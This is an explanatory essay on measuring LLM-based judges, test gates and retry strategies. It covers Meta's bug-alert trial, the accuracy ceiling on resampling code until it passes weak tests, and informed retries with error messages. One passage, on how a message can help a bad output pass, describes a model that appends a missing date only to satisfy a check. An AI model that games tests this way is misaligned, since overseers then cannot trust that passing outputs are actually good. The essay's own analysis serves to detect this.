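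The kappas are low partly because of how the scores work. A RubFake score of 0 means the rules provide no information, but the calculation counts it as a disagreement if the models call the same candidate a false alarm. RubFake also gives a higher score to a suspected bug that an engineer could quickly dismiss if the suspicion were wrong. The judges estimate only how likely a bug is, so RubFake and the judges would sometimes rank candidates differently even if they agreed on every fact.

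### High precision when almost everything is a false alarm

Among 600 candidates, more than 98% of those the judges rejected were false alarms. Rejecting them automatically reduced the number that people had to read by about 70%. The same reviewers could then cover about 3.3 times as many candidates, although the paper gives the figure as four.

In a footnote, Becker and colleagues warn that almost all the candidates were false alarms, so a method that rejected every one would also have had high precision. They consider the 70% saving the more important result.

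Suppose 12 of the 600 candidates (2%) were real bugs, and someone rejected 420 of the candidates at random. About 98% of the rejected ones would be false alarms, but eight of the 12 bugs would be lost. A perfect judge that rejected 420 false alarms and no bugs would have a precision of 100%. The whole range from guessing to perfection would then lie between 98% and 100%. In general, rejecting candidates at random has an expected precision of

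1 − (share of candidates that are real bugs)

The saving in work has the same weakness, since rejecting 70% at random would also cut the reading by 70%. The share of real bugs that the judges rejected is missing. If they rejected 420 of the 600 with a precision of just over 98%, up to eight of those rejected could be real bugs, as many as engineers confirmed in the whole trial.

Becker and colleagues believe that they lost no real bugs by discarding the lowest-scoring candidates. They base this mainly on their own reading of the candidates, because they asked a change's author only when a candidate looked promising. The 600 candidates also appear to be the ones they drew the rules from, and they used what they learned from reviewing candidates to improve the judges, so the 600 were not fresh test cases. It is also unclear exactly what the judges rejected, because the paper gives the cut-off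 for the median rating as 0 (Medium), although the lowest score is −1 (Low).

The team could have asked engineers about a random sample of 299 rejected candidates. If all 299 had been intended changes, the team could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 1% of rejected candidates were bugs. At three minutes per candidate, engineers would have needed about 15 hours.

Even this would miss bugs for which the system never produced a failing test. Harman and colleagues point out that the share of all bugs that tests catch can only be estimated, for example by planting faults or counting the bugs that later reach users.

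### Filters tested on known bugs

Other researchers have measured how many real bugs a filter discards by testing it on warnings that people had already checked. The warnings came from static analysis tools, which check code for bugs without running it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 of these warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 105 pointed to real bugs. One older model called every warning a false alarm, so it found no bugs, yet its precision in identifying false alarms was 76%.

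The best method that Du and colleagues tried combined a language model with static analysis. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of false alarms, but it also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Its precision, the share of discarded warnings that were false alarms, was 93% to 96%. With GPT-4o, it removed 98% of false alarms and lost 25% of bugs. If only 2% of the warnings had been real, GPT-4o's error rates would have given a precision of 99.5%, but the method would still have lost a quarter of the bugs.

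The loss can be larger when a model makes the final decision. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 200 warnings about Android driver code, including 40 confirmed bugs. Filters that left the decision to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 discarded between 11 and 18 of the confirmed bugs.

Li and colleagues instead had the model write a small program that isolated the suspicious code. Their filter discarded a warning only if a conventional analyser could rule out the error in that program and the program passed checks for important omissions. With GPT-5.5, this removed 64% of the false alarms and lost none of the 40 bugs, though that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 7%. The filters that relied on the model's own verdict were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because they removed more false alarms and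 there were four false alarms for every bug.

Meta could not simply copy this method, because an analyser that can sometimes prove an error is impossible still cannot prove what an engineer intended.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a later system for Meta's task that applies fixed rules before using a model. The rules settle the clear cases. For instance, a test that behaves identically on both versions is no evidence of a bug. For the remaining cases, a model answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a different result breaks behaviour that the change should have preserved, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a verdict.

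Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 changes to Python programs, half of which had introduced a known bug. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, ORION flagged 49 of the 77 faulty changes (64%) and 34 of the 77 others. Two researchers agreed in only 38 of the 49 cases that ORION's evidence related to the bug developers had reported. In the other 11, ORION may have been right by accident.

They also ran ORION on 1,459 recent changes in four open-source projects. It gave 28 warnings, and maintainers have confirmed eight bugs. If it had flagged 34 out of every 77 sound changes, as it did in the first experiment, it would have given more than 600 warnings. ORION evidently flags ordinary changes much less often, so the share of bugs it finds among them may also be far from 64%.

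### Forty-one messages to engineers

From mid-September to the end of October 2025, Meta's team sent 41 engineers a chat message asking whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight of them (19.5%) confirmed a bug. With so few messages, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%. The paper mentions seven bugs at one point, but 19.5% matches eight.

A detailed analysis of the eight bugs found that four would have caused serious failures. Two of the others led engineers to add protective code, and the remaining two were in changes that engineers abandoned. Becker and colleagues would expect only 5% to 20% of bugs to be serious, and suggest that selecting risky changes raised the share. That is plausible, but even if only 20% of bugs were serious, a group of eight would contain four or more serious ones about 6% of the time.

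The 19.5% covers only alerts that a person had chosen to send, so it does not show how accurate the rules and judges would be on their own. The team also sent many of the messages while it was still developing RubFake's rules, which makes the result weak evidence about the finished version.

For each confirmed bug, about four engineers received an alert about a change they had intended. In 2025, Harman and colleagues had suggested a precision of at least 80%, or at most one false alarm for every four bugs, as a conservative target that should suit most applications. About four false alarms per bug proved acceptable in the trial because engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss each one.

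### When an alert is worth sending

Becker and colleagues argue that the decision to send an alert should depend on both how likely it is to be right and how long it would take to dismiss if it were wrong. An engineer can quickly answer a message such as "this expression used to be true and is now false; is that expected?" A message about the order of some elements in a large data structure may take far longer, because the engineer has to work out whether the new order matters. If a question takes ten times as long to answer, the team can tolerate only a tenth as many false alarms per bug.

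This argument can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability that an alert is about a real bug, B the time saved by catching that bug now, and C the time an engineer spends dismissing a wrong alert. Sending the alert is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which an alert is worth sending:

p > C / (B + C)

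Suppose that catching a bug early saves ten hours, or 600 minutes, and that a candidate has a 2% chance of being a real bug. An alert then saves 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes on average. If the engineer can dismiss a wrong alert in two minutes, sending the alert wastes 0.98 × 2, or about two minutes, on average, and the system should send it. If dismissing it takes 20 minutes, sending it wastes 19.6 minutes on average, and the system should not. Twenty minutes is realistic for a difficult alert, since Du and colleagues found that two rounds of checking take about that long for a static analysis warning at Tencent.

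| Time to dismiss a wrong alert | Send if the chance of a bug exceeds | False alarms worth accepting per bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.33% | 300 |
| 20 minutes | 3.2% | 30 |

A team can therefore catch more bugs by making wrong alerts easier to dismiss, even if its judges don't improve. Meta's messages describe the change in behaviour instead of showing the test, and they arrive while the engineer still remembers the code. Only an engineer who is surprised by the change has to look at the test.

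The inequality treats each alert separately, but alerts affect one another. Engineers who receive hundreds of false alarms for every bug may stop reading carefully and dismiss real bugs too. If they dismissed half the real bugs, the expected benefit would halve, and the lowest acceptable probability would roughly double, to 0.66% for the two-minute question and 6.3% for the 20-minute one. Harman and colleagues warn that engineers may abandon a testing tool if it wastes too much of their time. They count a correct alert that an engineer rejects as a kind of false alarm, because it takes the engineer's time and fixes nothing.

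Choosing the alerts also takes people time. If the 33 wrong alerts in Meta's trial took engineers three minutes each, they took less than two hours in total. If the team spent five minutes reading each candidate, reading all 600 took 50 hours. The judges' 70% reduction would save 35 of those hours, far more than the engineers spent on wrong alerts.

A team also has to know p to apply the inequality. Meta's scores do not provide it, because Becker and colleagues designed them to rank candidates, and a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of a bug. RubFake's scores are even harder to convert because they already include how easy an alert is to dismiss. To estimate p, the team would have to group candidates by score and ask engineers how many in each group were real bugs. Correcting the judges' pass rate for their errors would require similar labels.

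When engineers can answer a question very quickly, this takes many labels. To show with 95% confidence that a group of candidates falls below the 0.33% threshold, the team would need about 900 answers without a bug. At two minutes each, those answers would take 30 hours of engineers' time.

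## Resampling code until it passes its tests

In Meta's systems, a language model writes unit tests for code. A model can also write the program itself, with existing unit tests serving as the gate. If the program fails, the system generates another, and it can repeat this until one passes. Researchers call this resampling, and it raised hopes that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one by making enough attempts.

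Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling has a limit on accuracy that more attempts cannot remove. Some wrong programs pass the tests, and the system stops at the first program that passes and returns it, whether or not it is correct.

### Small test suites as the gate, larger ones as the check

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two similar collections of short programming problems. Other researchers had already expanded the unit tests of both into much larger suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran them on the larger suites. They counted an accepted program as a false accept if it failed the larger suite.

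The models included GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 family, Cohere's Command family, and small older models such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen. Each generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. Command Light generated 1,000 per HumanEval problem, because with fewer attempts too many problems had no passing program. The team removed problems whose test suites were broken or contradicted each other, which left 150 HumanEval problems and 321 MBPP problems.

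One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program returned them but cut off their decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. Incorrect programs that passed the tests also broke the prompt's style rules, such as how to name variables, more often than correct programs did.

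Some programs counted as false accepts were not clearly wrong. One MBPP problem asks for all words of at least four characters in a text. GPT-3.5's program split the text at the spaces, so it returned "long." with the full stop attached and failed the larger test suite. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems are ambiguous about unusual inputs. They expect this to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not check.

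The larger suites may also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on an input that a model generated. If HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have similar gaps, the true number of false accepts is higher than the Princeton team counted.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Take a single problem, and let r be the chance that the model's program is correct. With a and b again the shares of good and bad outputs that pass, one attempt passes with probability

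s = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The system posts a correct program at the first attempt with probability r × a. It makes a second attempt only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − s, and a third only if both fail. Adding up n attempts gives a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives in a more general form:

P(correct program posted) = (r × a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

With more attempts, the second factor approaches 1, because some program almost certainly passes eventually. The first factor, P(correct | pass), is the chance that a program that passes is correct. It stays the same however many attempts are made, so it is the ceiling for that problem. The ceiling for a set of problems is the average of their individual ceilings.

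Stroebl and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on HumanEval. On the harder problems, 13% of its programs were correct, and they estimated that the original tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The ceiling is therefore 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25), or 37%. Unlimited attempts would nearly triple the model's success rate on these problems, but for 63% of the problems, the program that passed would be wrong.

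If a strong model's first-attempt accuracy is above a weak model's accuracy ceiling, the weak model cannot catch up with any amount of computing. Stroebl and colleagues found this in many comparisons of weaker models with GPT-4o.

False rejects do not create such a ceiling. If a test never accepts a wrong program, b is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, even if the test rejects most correct programs, because the system can keep trying until one passes. Proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical proof, almost never accept a wrong proof.

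Resampling code until it passes its tests can barely improve accuracy when there are few tests. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that on CodeContests, a collection of competitive-programming problems, a single test accepted 86.3% of the wrong programs written by one small model. If 20% of that model's programs for a problem were correct, resampling until one passed that test would raise its accuracy to only 22%.

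### Why weaker models had more false accepts

Of the programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that happen to satisfy a few tests.

A simpler explanation is that weaker models write more wrong programs for every correct one, so a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. Iyengar reanalysed the Princeton team's programs and measured how often the wrong ones passed. The weaker models' mistakes were easier to catch. On HumanEval, 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs passed, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's, and across 17 models the rate rose almost steadily with accuracy.

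These findings are compatible because one concerns the share of wrong programs that pass and the other concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. If each model writes 1,000 programs, the weak model's 100 correct programs pass, along with about 14 of its 900 wrong ones at Vicuna's rate, so about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's 900 correct programs pass, along with 31 of its 100 wrong ones at GPT-4o's rate, so only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

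Iyengar presents the result as a replication of the Princeton finding, but the paper by Stroebl and colleagues is mainly about the share of passing programs that are wrong, which moves in the opposite direction. When a team upgrades its model, the posted programs will probably improve, but the tests may catch a smaller share of the new model's mistakes.

Model judges have the same difficulty with strong models. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject. Strong models can stay consistent with an early mistake through to the end, so the judge is more likely to accept the wrong answer.

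Poor tests let many wrong programs pass. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, more than 10% of the programs that passed were wrong. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these problems than on the full sets.

### Why retried outputs are worse

In the earlier example, every input was equally difficult, so retries left the share of bad outputs unchanged. That share rises if difficulty varies.

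Suppose that 80% of inputs are easy, and the model's output is good 99% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and its output is good 54% of the time. As before, 90% of first outputs are good overall, and the test passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. For 1,000 inputs, a retry-once policy gives:

| | Outputs tested | Passed | Bad among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1,000 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
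| Retry | 125 | 91 | 7.4 (8.1%) |
| Both attempts | | 966 | 27.4 (2.8%) |

Hard inputs make up 20% of the total but 63% of the failures, since 79 of the 200 hard inputs fail and only 46 of the 800 easy ones do. Outputs that pass on the retry are therefore more than three times as likely to be bad as those that pass at first. The final pass rate is 96.6%, lower than the 98.4% expected if all inputs were equally difficult.

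The share of passing outputs that are bad rises with further attempts. It is 13.5% on the third attempt and approaches 15.2%, the rate for hard inputs alone. If the system retried until every output passed, 3.2% of all the outputs it posted would be bad.

A team that watches only the final pass rate would see it rise with each attempt and might miss a drop in the quality of the outputs that pass. To check for one, the team could have people label a sample of the outputs that passed on a retry, separately from those that passed the first time. ICLR's developers did not report such a comparison, so it is unknown whether the feedback that passed on a retry was worse than the rest.

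The Princeton team observed the same effect in real programs. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so the later attempts went to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false accepts rose steeply with the number of attempts.

### The best number of attempts

Resampling never lowers the chance of posting a correct program, so if wrong programs do no harm and computing is free, the system should keep trying. Stroebl and colleagues accounted for harm by scoring a correct program 1, no program 0, and a wrong program 0, −1, −2, −4 or −8, depending on how much harm they assumed. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per problem 1,000 times and averaged the score for each possible limit on attempts.

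When the loss from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the loss was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

A simplified calculation in the paper's appendix shows why. It treats 58% of HumanEval problems as easy for Llama 3.1 8B, with 87% of its programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The original tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. For 1,000 problems, these figures imply:

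| Attempt | Correct programs added | Wrong programs added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 |
| All later attempts | 28 | 49 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile but the third is not, because the third adds 28 correct programs and 39 wrong ones. If a wrong program does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after one attempt. Above a ratio of about five, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

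But if the cost is less than about 0.6 times that value, every further attempt is worthwhile. The best number of attempts therefore depends heavily on the cost, and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of what that cost is in any real deployment. A December 2024 version of the paper, *Inference Scaling fLaws*, put the best number below ten "under realistic assumptions". The current abstract omits that condition and gives the number as "often fewer than 10".

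The result also varies between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false accepts rose more slowly, and the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was small. The team could not explain the difference.

The same reasoning can justify one retry. In the example with 80% easy inputs, suppose a bad output does ten times as much harm as a good one does good. The retry adds about 84 good outputs and 7.4 bad ones, which is a small net gain. A third attempt would add about 18 good outputs and three bad ones, which is a net loss.

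### How far the results reach

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model and any kind of output as long as the test accepts some wrong answers and the attempts on a given problem are independent. The optimal numbers of attempts are less general because they come from short coding problems, human-written tests, and models from 2024 or earlier.

The experiment also had almost no false rejects. The team removed problems on which the original tests rejected a program that the larger suite accepted, and the results did not change much. False rejects can be far more common with other test suites. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents on reviving old software, reports that an audit of its own tests found 28 defects, of which 24 caused false rejects and two caused false accepts. In all but one case, the researchers had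 first blamed the model.

A gate that allows only one attempt can do more harm than good if it rejects correct outputs. Iyengar studied a coding agent's attempts to fix 492 real software issues from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, with a language model scoring each fix. Without a gate, 32.5% of first attempts solved the issue. When the gate withheld every fix that scored below 0.5, the share of issues solved fell to 25.1%, so the gate rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes. This measure counts a withheld fix and a wrong one as equally bad, so a team that considers wrong fixes worse might still want the gate.

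When Iyengar chose thresholds from a labelled sample, the best plan used no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two and a stricter one from four onwards. With more attempts, the system can reject more good fixes and still have chances to produce another, and the stricter gate accepts fewer bad ones.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that when a test gives a score, accuracy on a given problem depends on the test's ROC curve, which shows the shares of good and bad outputs that pass at each threshold. They also prove that results from a few attempts generally cannot predict results from many, so a team that measures its gate with two attempts should be cautious about estimating the accuracy it would get with 50.

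Asking more judges is a less reliable way to raise the limit on accuracy. Iyengar compared the verdict of one randomly chosen model judge with a majority vote over nine such verdicts. On a set of difficult science questions, the vote accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and accuracy with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight available judges, and so by the majority vote too.

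### Spreading attempts over many problems

The Princeton experiments allot attempts to each problem separately. A team with a fixed budget for many problems can also choose which problem to try next. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, propose a method called Reset-and-Discard. The system tries every problem once, sets aside those whose answers pass, and repeats this with the remaining problems until the budget runs out.

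Meir and colleagues compare Reset-and-Discard with solve-to-completion, in which the system stays on one problem until an answer passes. Each failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a problem that has failed less often. They prove that Reset-and-Discard is better on average whenever the test's false-accept and false-reject rates add up to less than 1, which means that the test accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

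They tried both policies with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and simulated a test with known error rates. The table shows the share of problems for which the system accepted a correct answer. The budget is the total number of attempts divided by the number of problems:

| Test | Policy | Budget of 1 | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Solve-to-completion | 33.6% | 66.7% | 98.3% |
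| Perfect | Reset-and-Discard | 81.3% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| 25% false accepts, 5% false rejects | Solve-to-completion | 67.5% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 25% false accepts, 5% false rejects | Reset-and-Discard | 77.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

With the faulty test, both policies level off at 90.3%. Reset-and-Discard reaches that level in fewer attempts but cannot exceed it, because a wrong answer that passes the test removes the problem from the pool just as a right one does. With the smallest budget, however, the faulty test doubles solve-to-completion's result, because it lets the system leave a hard problem early, though often by accepting a wrong answer.

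On 266 real software issues, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than solve-to-completion to solve between 5% and 25% of them. But solve-to-completion is a weak baseline, because it can make hundreds of attempts at an issue that the agent almost never solves. A gate that limits each input to two attempts avoids this. On HumanEval, with a budget of three attempts per problem, making two attempts in a row before moving on solved 81.7% of problems, while making one at a time solved 84.5%.

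On GSM8K, answers accepted in later rounds are also much more likely to be wrong. In the first round, the faulty test accepts right answers to 77.3% of the problems and wrong answers to about 4.7%, so roughly 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. Later rounds add right answers to another 13% of the problems and wrong answers to about 5%, so 28% of the answers accepted after the first round are wrong. If a wrong answer does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, it is better to stop after one round and leave the remaining 18% of problems unanswered.

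## Fresh attempts, error messages and repairs after a failed test

Resampling runs the original prompt again after every failure. This is a blind retry, because the model receives no information about the failure. ICLR's rerun of its whole pipeline was also a blind retry. A system can instead make an informed retry, in which it shows the model the failed output and an error message, or it can keep the output and repair only the faulty part. Informed retries and repairs need a test that identifies the fault, while a blind retry only needs a test that detects failure.

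### Why attempts at the same task fail together

For n attempts, the formula for independent retries of equally hard tasks becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate of one attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, compares this formula with published results for three coding agents, programs that use a language model to fix software issues:

| Agent | Attempts | Solved at first attempt | Solved within all attempts | Formula predicts |
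|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 3 | 76.1% | 81.2% | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 5 | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 5 | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

An issue counts as solved if any attempt solves it, so the table shows what each agent could achieve if a perfect test screened its attempts. All three agents gained far less from extra attempts than the formula predicts.

Yang attributes Verdent's shortfall to context contamination. A model's context is the text it reads before it writes, and after a failure this may still include the failed attempt. The model may then build on its own mistake. Yang cites developers' reports of agents that kept returning to an address that had already failed. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later attempt with a lower probability p₁, so the share solved within K attempts is

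p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹)

With p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113, the model gives a solve rate of 81.2% after three attempts. Yang reports that this fits Verdent's result with an error below 0.001, but Yang calculated p₁ from the same 81.2%, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

Unequal difficulty explains Verdent's figures just as well. Suppose the agent can never solve 18.8% of the issues and each attempt has a 93.7% chance of solving any of the others. One attempt would then solve 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of all issues and three attempts would solve 81.2%, even if the agent started each attempt with an empty context. Yang accepts unequal difficulty as the explanation for USEagent and OpenHands, whose attempts did start fresh.

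Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* doesn't make clear whether the agent could see its earlier failures. It states only that the agent had "three consecutive attempts on the same issue". The report compares this to the way developers try something and roll it back, which could mean that each attempt started afresh.

The recovery rates show no sign of contamination either. Two further attempts solved 21% of the issues that Verdent's agent had failed at first. Four further attempts from a fresh start solved 24% of the issues that USEagent and OpenHands had failed at first. Verdent's agent therefore recovered at least as well per attempt, although the comparison is rough because the agents and their failed issues differ.

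Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and calculates that this would let Verdent's agent solve 21% more tasks. The calculation assumes that fresh attempts are independent, but the results for USEagent and OpenHands contradict this. If differences in task difficulty explain the whole shortfall, clearing the context would not help.

Contamination from earlier errors occurs in some settings. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which Sinha and others planted errors in a model's history. The model's later work got worse, but less so when it reasoned before answering. A team could measure contamination in its own system by randomly keeping or clearing the context before retrying tasks that have failed once, then comparing the success rates.

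Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, tested how well current models recover from failure. They started three GPT-5.6 models from 12 saved states in which an agent had already failed, and had them retry the task, verify the current result or hand over to a new agent. With the actions that had done best in a separate set of runs, the models succeeded about 1% to 8% of the time. But the model failed to follow the experiment's protocol in 487 of the 864 runs, and the researchers did not run the same tasks from a clean start. The low rates could therefore come from the inherited state, the difficulty of the tasks or the protocol.

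### When a low success rate is worth retrying

Liu and colleagues avoided contamination by giving models 32 separate attempts at each arithmetic problem. Some problems used base 7, which has only the digits 0 to 6, so the number seven is "10". The table shows three results for small DeepSeek models in base 7, with 50 problems for each length of number:

| Model and task | First attempt | Within 32 attempts | Formula predicts |
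|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, adding three-digit numbers | 8% | 98% | 93% |
| 14B model, multiplying six-digit numbers | 14% | 84% | 99% |
| 1.5B model, multiplying numbers of seven to ten digits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the addition problems, retries succeeded about as often as they would if attempts were independent. The result was higher than the formula predicts, but the 8% rate comes from only four correct answers to 50 problems. With a true rate of 11.5%, the formula would give 98%. The model could solve almost every addition problem given enough attempts.

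The 14B model had a higher first-attempt success rate on its multiplication problems, but it left eight of the 50 unsolved. If its attempts were independent, fewer than one unsolved problem would be expected. On the longest multiplications, the 1.5B model made 6,400 attempts, none of them correct.

First attempts alone often can't show whether a model is unable to do a task or just rarely succeeds at it. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each problem has a 36% chance of getting no correct answers on the first attempt at 50 problems. After 32 attempts at each problem, it would be expected to have solved nearly half of them. A team can learn more from a few dozen retries on a sample of failures than from measuring the first-attempt rate more precisely.

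An ordinary program can check arithmetic exactly, so making 32 attempts carries no risk of posting a wrong answer. A fallible test may pass a wrong answer, and the accuracy ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described limits how much additional attempts can help.

### Retries with an error message

Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, made informed retries a standard part of DSPy, a framework for building programs out of several calls to language models. The developer writes a test as ordinary code or as a question to a model, and adds a message for the case when it fails. For the email assistant, the message might be "The shortened version leaves out the date of the meeting." The system then works as follows:

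1. The model writes an output, and the system runs the test.
2. If the output fails, the system returns to the call that wrote it and adds the failed output and the message to the prompt.
3. The model writes a new output, and the system tests it. This continues until an output passes or the attempts run out.
4. If no output has passed, the next step depends on which of two commands the developer used. "Assert" stops the program with an error. "Suggest" records the failure and lets the output through.

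Only Assert can block an output. It suits a property that later steps depend on, such as a data format that another program has to read. Suggest is better for a preference, such as a friendly tone, where an imperfect output is better than none.

In a task that required quiz answers in JSON, a common data format, assertions raised the share of valid outputs from 37.6% to 98.8%. In another task, they did not improve the quality of tweets. Singhvi and colleagues did not compare these results with blind retries, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. But reaching 98.8% with blind retries would have taken nine or ten independent attempts, and more if failures were correlated, so the error message probably helped with JSON, where the fault is easy to describe and correct.

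DSPy no longer supports assertions. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, BestOfN and Refine replaced them in version 2.6. BestOfN retries without feedback. After each failure, Refine has a model write feedback based on the previous output and the test's code, then adds it as a hint to the next attempt. Both tools give each attempt a new identifier because DSPy stores the answers to earlier calls and would otherwise return the same failed text.

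BestOfN returns the highest-scoring output even if none reaches the required score. A developer who replaces Assert with BestOfN and changes nothing else will start posting outputs that Assert would have withheld. To keep withholding them, the developer has to test the returned output again and decide what to do if it fails.

### Do informed retries beat blind ones?

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared the two directly. Four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded to requests in areas such as law, finance and programming. An automatic evaluator scored each output from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as safety, reliability and transparency. Of the 4,276 outputs, 426 (10%) failed because their overall score was below 7.

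The team then tried three responses on all 426 failures, with up to three attempts each. It ran the prompt again, gave the same model the evaluator's feedback, or had a separate safety-tuned model rewrite the output using that feedback. Another model rated how useful the results were, from 1 to 5:

| Response | Passed | Passed on five "fixable" qualities | Average final score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
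| Blind retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Same model with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Rewrite by a separate model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

The paper bases its main claim on a comparison of the 96.9% for rewriting with the 49.1% for blind retries. The two methods differ in the model used as well as in the information it receives. The developers also instructed the rewriting model to satisfy all eight qualities, then used their own evaluator to check whether it had. The rewritten outputs were rated less useful than the original failures (3.65 compared with 4.70).

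Comparing blind retries with retries in which the same model receives feedback isolates the effect of the message. Feedback rescued about 48 more of the 426 outputs than blind retries did, or about 29 more counting only the qualities that Verma and colleagues consider fixable. These gains are too large to be chance, but they are much smaller than the headline difference. Feedback brought more outputs above the threshold but did not raise the average final score, and 21 of the outputs that still failed had got worse.

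The benefit of feedback varied by subject. Feedback raised the pass rate from 53% to 73% in finance but made no difference in customer support, where blind retries already corrected 95.5% of failures. In education, feedback corrected one output fewer than blind retries did, although there were only 14 failures to compare.

Blind retries again succeeded far less often than independent attempts would have. Since 90% of all outputs passed, three independent retries would have produced a passing output for 99.9% of the failures, twice the actual share. Most failures therefore came from prompts on which the models were likely to fail again.

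The test itself may have caused some of these repeated failures. More than 80% of all outputs scored poorly on transparency, accountability and inclusivity, and Verma and colleagues attribute these low scores to lasting properties of language models. But 175 of the 426 failures were in programming, and good code may not need to acknowledge the role of AI or present several perspectives. Automatic scores, not human labels, identified the failures, so nobody knows how many were false rejects. If the test is wrong, an error message only helps the model meet a bad requirement.

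### How a message can help a bad output pass

Suppose a test checks a shortened email by searching for the date of the meeting. If the system tells the model that "14 May" is missing, the model may add "14 May" at the end without saying what happens then. The new email passes but is no more useful than the first. Test cases drawn from first attempts would include few emails like this, so they would understate the test's false-accept rate on informed retries.

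The accuracy ceiling assumes that each retry of a task is independent and as likely to succeed as the last, as do the proofs by Liu and colleagues. Feedback breaks that assumption. Retries with feedback may therefore produce more good outputs, or more bad ones that satisfy the wording of the test, and only human labels can show which has happened.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe a system that uses a language model to turn sentences such as "patients may view their own records" into code that decides who gets access. If the generated code leaves out the ownership condition, every patient can view every record. Ordinary code therefore checks that when a sentence contains a phrase such as "their own", the generated rule has a matching condition. If the condition is missing, the system sends the model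 a specific error message and prompts it to correct the rule.

The share of rules missing a required ownership condition fell from 60% to 0%, but this was a drop from three of five rules to none of five, and zero failures in five is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Rules missing a condition about status, such as "pending" orders, fell from four of nine to none. The error message may not account for all of the improvement, because the rules with the higher failure rates came from a single prompt without any of the system's other steps. The comparison also counts only whether a condition is present, not whether it is correct, and the error message is itself an instruction to include the condition.

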